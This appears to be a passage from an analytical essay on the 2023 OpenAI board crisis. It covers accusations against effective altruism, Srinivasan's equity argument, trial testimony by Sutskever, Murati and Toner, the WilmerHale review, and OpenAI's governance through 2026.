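During the crisis, other people in technology criticized effective altruists much more harshly than Srinivasan did in the surviving accounts of his posts. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase and Srinivasan's former boss, wrote that if this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is a hostile nickname for people who want AI slowed down. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted Armstrong's remark but thought it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed.

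The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla left out the condition when he wrote of the board members' "religion" of effective altruism in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. But only two of the four who voted to fire Altman had known ties to the movement. Khosla had invested in OpenAI and stood to lose money if it collapsed.

The technology newsletter Pirate Wires went furthest. In *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, its editor, Solana, blamed a "decel cult" that feared a "Bad AI God" and, he said, had captured the nonprofit. He combined the directors' documented links to effective altruist organisations with guesses about their psychology. He reasoned that because they had no money at stake, they must have wanted status among other believers. That doesn't follow, because a director with no shares might be trying to carry out the charity's mission.

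The article's religious language resembles Srinivasan's, and he told Labenz that he had recently been on the Pirate Wires podcast, where he talked about a freedom to compute "with open source AI and no compute limits". But the article's words are Solana's alone. Solana ended by asking why everyone had cheered for Microsoft, a "hopelessly-centralized corporation" tied to the government, and decided that Microsoft was probably still better than the board, whereas Srinivasan wanted neither to have control.

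### The movement in 2026

In September 2026 the Trump administration joined the attack on effective altruism. After several AI leaders called for slower development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian", and David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the administration feared falling behind China. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the president's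 allies were targeting Dario Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism", although Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist.

Later events fit only part of what Srinivasan said in 2023. He expected the state to use safety advocates to gain control of AI, but the federal government treated them as opponents. His suspicion that officials mainly want control has held up better. According to Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the effective altruism movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". This suggests that he wanted his department to decide how it uses AI, and safety advocates were obstructing that.

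The campaign does not seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Effective altruists replied that their critics had misdescribed them. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, wrote that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), who helped launch the movement, wrote in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that $1.4 billion had been directed to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, enough to save an expected 340,000 lives. These are good answers to anyone who thinks the movement is only a doomsday cult, but they don't address Srinivasan's argument, because effective altruists could be right about charity and still be wrong about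 what governments will do with AI.

Other critics made nearly the opposite complaint, that effective altruists are too close to the companies building AI. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) also thought they were too willing to hand the future to AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued from the left that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. On the rationalist forum LessWrong, a commenter on the post *personal statement on joining the openai board* wrote that AI companies had "heavily captured" AI safety, and admitted to acting with too little integrity while affiliated with OpenAI.

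The blogger Scott Alexander argued that safety-minded companies should build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalist plan to win the race, because in both cases people who think of themselves as the good guys speed up. By his account, some of the people Srinivasan's allies called decels are accelerating AI.

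They may also profit from it. In November 2026 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, told The Sunday Times that Anthropic's stock market flotation would bring "a huge unlock of charitable money" over the following year. nescio13 (2026) quoted the interview in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* and wondered whether this was like winning a hand of whist on the Titanic.

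## Did effective altruism cause the firing, and did shared ownership reverse it?

Khosla, Solana and others in technology blamed effective altruists for Altman's removal. Srinivasan is not known to have joined them during the crisis, but in December he said it had ended as it did because OpenAI's employees owned shares in the company.

When these theories first circulated, the directors had explained almost nothing. Much of what they left out emerged later in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, and the case went to trial in spring 2026.

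### The evidence for an ideological firing

Most of the support for the theory comes from Toner's conduct. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published a paper that criticised how OpenAI had released ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot. Altman confronted her about it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two days before the firing, senior staff were discussing how to distance OpenAI further from effective altruism, in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. The movement was therefore already causing tension inside the company before outsiders began to blame it.

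According to Sutskever's testimony, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, executives told the directors after the firing that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in even blunter words, that it would be consistent. He also described a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

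Both episodes came after the firing, so they are better evidence of what some directors would accept in a crisis than of why the board fired Altman. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A director who took the charter seriously could consider a merger, or even the end of the company, without being an effective altruist. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, though he was sure that November 2023 was not such a case.

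The directors' choice of Shear also looks suspicious, because he had publicly favoured slowing AI. But when he took the job, Shear wrote on X that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that he would not have accepted without its support for commercializing OpenAI's models. He was relying on what the directors had told him, but a board that wanted to stop the company's progress would have had little reason to tell him it supported commercialization.

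### The complaints about Altman

Sutskever testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The outside directors then asked him for evidence, and he thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Sutskever believed the right response was to fire Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

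Sutskever's and D'Angelo's roles in the firing are hard to reconcile with a plot by effective altruists. Neither has any reported tie to the movement, and Sutskever had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023. He considered Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI and had at one point supported removing her from the board. Yet he supplied the written case against Altman and cast one of the four votes needed to fire him.

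Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She still tried to rehire him within two days of the firing, so she evidently did not think these faults outweighed the damage of losing him.

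Altman's reported attempt to remove Toner helps explain why the directors hurried. The New Yorker reported in December 2023 that he had approached other directors individually about replacing her. When the directors compared what he had told them, some concluded that he had misrepresented their colleagues' views. A person familiar with Altman's side admitted that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied that he had tried to manipulate anyone. The board then had three insiders and three outsiders. If Toner had gone and Sutskever had stayed loyal, Altman would have had three votes out of five and could have chosen the next directors.

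Toner's account at the trial was similar. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Altman disputed this description. Musk's lawyer then reminded him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them, according to The Mendocino Voice. The jury rejected Musk's suit, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). But the suit was about OpenAI's shift away from its original purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

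The directors may have been wrong about some of it. In his memo, Sutskever repeated a story about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the startup investor he previously ran. Murati had heard the story from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and told Sutskever, who never checked it with Lightcap. Sutskever also suggested other people in the memo for the directors to interview, but he recalled no discussion of speaking to them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience. These are serious criticisms of the decision, but they do not change the motive, because directors can sincerely believe a complaint and act on it without having checked it.

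The lawyers on each side had reasons to ask about different parts of the story. Musk's lawyer asked about lying, while OpenAI's asked about Toner's links to Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Sutskever had some reason to soften his testimony about Altman, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, but he confirmed what he had written.

### What WilmerHale found

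Two of the new directors, Taylor and Summers, oversaw the promised investigation into Altman's conduct and chose the law firm WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors' original statement about Altman's lack of candour accurately described their reasons. In the lawyers' view, the directors had acted within their powers but too quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and his conduct "did not mandate removal".

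The findings directly contradict the theory of a coup to slow AI. But OpenAI stood to benefit from them, since customers and regulators would have been alarmed to learn that the board had fired its chief executive over an unsafe product. The public saw only a summary. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi called the investigation "mostly fake" and complained that it had produced no public report. He drew on a 2026 New Yorker article that described an inquiry focused narrowly on possible crimes. Sutskever had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but said he was too far removed to judge the investigation.

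The finding about motive is still credible without relying on OpenAI's account, because Toner also described a loss of trust. She lost her board seat when Altman returned and had no reason to protect him.

### How safety entered the dispute

Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether another executive thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he had known about this only secondhand. thezvi also relayed The New Yorker's account that an employee told McCauley, as she was leaving a board meeting, that Microsoft had released an early version of a model in India without completing a required safety review. Altman had spent hours briefing the directors without mentioning this.

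Directors who expect AI to become dangerous have a special reason to object if their chief executive misleads them about safety reviews. Sutskever wrote that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". Toner and McCauley probably thought something similar, and effective altruism may have influenced the decision by making them less willing to overlook his behaviour. But Murati and D'Angelo also took the complaints about honesty seriously, and no testimony shows that the four directors agreed to slow OpenAI's research.

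### Srinivasan's equity argument

On The Cognitive Revolution, Srinivasan used OpenAI to illustrate how shares help people cooperate. He mentioned the crisis only in passing, while explaining why an AI would find human followers hard to control.

In Srinivasan's reasoning, a company with three employees, each of whom can win or lose, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. Everyone wins in one, everyone loses in another, and in the other six some win while others lose. Suppose one employee could earn an extra $200,000 by winning an internal fight that ruins the company. If she owns no shares, she may start the fight. If she owns shares worth $2 million as long as the company survives, the fight would leave her $1.8 million worse off. Her two colleagues can do the same calculation about their own schemes, and all three will prefer the outcome in which everyone wins.

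With OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, the number of possible outcomes is 2<sup>770</sup>, which has 232 digits, so they could not have bargained over each one. Srinivasan argued that they didn't have to, because the value of their $80 billion company led them all to the same outcome.

The timing supports him. Employees expected to cash out some of their shares in a planned sale, and the firing put that sale in doubt. That plausibly motivated them to push for the firing to be reversed.

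### Why else might the staff have signed?

Employees' shares explain why they wanted OpenAI to survive, but they explain the letter less well. The signatories threatened to leave, and their shares would have lost most of their value if they all had. The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised them jobs. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said publicly that it would match their pay. Without that offer, employees with valuable shares would have had a strong reason to stay and keep the company running under Shear.

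The equity argument also has a free-rider problem. If 700 colleagues sign and Altman returns, an employee's shares recover whether or not she signed. Suppose her signature raises the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point. On a $2 million stake, that is worth $2,000 to her, which is little compensation if she could lose her job for signing. But once most of her colleagues have signed, signing carries little risk and refusing may be awkward. Peer pressure can therefore explain the last few hundred signatures better than money can.

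Sutskever is the most awkward case for Srinivasan. He voted to fire Altman even though, according to lawsuit evidence reported in TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*, his vested shares were worth $4 billion at the time. That figure needs caution because his lawyer would not let him give one in his deposition, but he confirmed that he owned a stake when he left OpenAI in 2024. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that Saturday, and told the trial that he had signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman, who fought to return, had no direct stake in OpenAI.

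Sutskever also failed to foresee the revolt, and had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". He was one of the company's largest individual shareholders, so he should have had a better chance of foreseeing the outcome if shared ownership made it so easy to see. Time reported that the directors misjudged the staff partly because senior leaders had come to them with complaints about Altman.

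Loyalty to Altman or fear of collapse would also have led employees to sign the letter. A collapse threatened their jobs and years of research as well as their shares. Nearly everyone signed, so comparing how often employees with large and small stakes did so can't separate these motives. Equity was probably an important reason for the revolt, but Srinivasan offered no evidence that it was the main one.

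His own scheme also suggests a less flattering description of what happened. He told The Cognitive Revolution that in large companies, groups can gang up on others and win what the others lose, and that "that's how politics happens". In November 2023 employees, executives and investors with money in OpenAI combined against outside directors who had none, and won. The directors' duty was to a mission meant to benefit humanity, and most of humanity owned no shares, so the best outcome for every shareholder could still be bad for the people the charity existed to serve.

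### Who controlled OpenAI?

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman but could not make the decision last. On a podcast that came up at the trial, Altman said that "in practice it didn't quite work" and called this a governance failure of its own, according to California Insider. His lawyer had him clarify that the old board had itself rehired him and appointed its successors, so the directors still held formal authority when they gave in.

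This complicates Srinivasan's warning about a single point of failure. Four people could throw the company into chaos without notice, as he feared, but they could not control what happened next. The staff succeeded by threatening to leave, and exit is the remedy Srinivasan prefers. They had somewhere to go because one of the world's largest companies had the money and computers to hire them. Power moved from the directors to Altman, his employees and his investors, but the technology stayed as centralized as before.

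Sutskever drew a gloomier lesson in his deposition, saying that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power and that saints would find it very hard to get the job. He said choosing that person will be much like choosing between politicians.

### OpenAI's board since the crisis

Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when the WilmerHale review ended. OpenAI also added three directors with experience of running large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. It strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline addresses a weakness of 2023, when the directors relied on a secret memo and one executive's screenshots.

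The October 2025 recapitalization left the nonprofit in formal control, with the power to appoint and replace the for-profit's directors. But its stake is only 26 per cent, and all but one of its directors also sit on the for-profit's board, according to the New Yorker passage that thezvi quoted. The same people must run a business that needs investors and decide when the charity's mission should override it. This overlap makes the two boards less likely to clash suddenly, but it also makes the nonprofit less likely to act as an independent check. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw little chance of another dramatic firing and thought the new directors were pressing the company harder for returns.

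The equity argument supports the same conclusion. By May 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported. That was about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. Shareholders now have far more to lose if the nonprofit makes a decision that threatens the business.

In September 2026 the nonprofit nevertheless gained a director who is openly alarmed about AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk. In his *personal statement on joining the openai board*, he estimated a 4 per cent risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15 per cent within three years. He described these as subjective beliefs that were not based on a precise model. His main worry was that AI systems might soon automate AI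 research and improve themselves faster than people could learn to align them.

Christiano did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He listed slowing development where necessary among the measures companies could take, which Altman's defenders had accused the old board of wanting. He wrote that his arrival was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.
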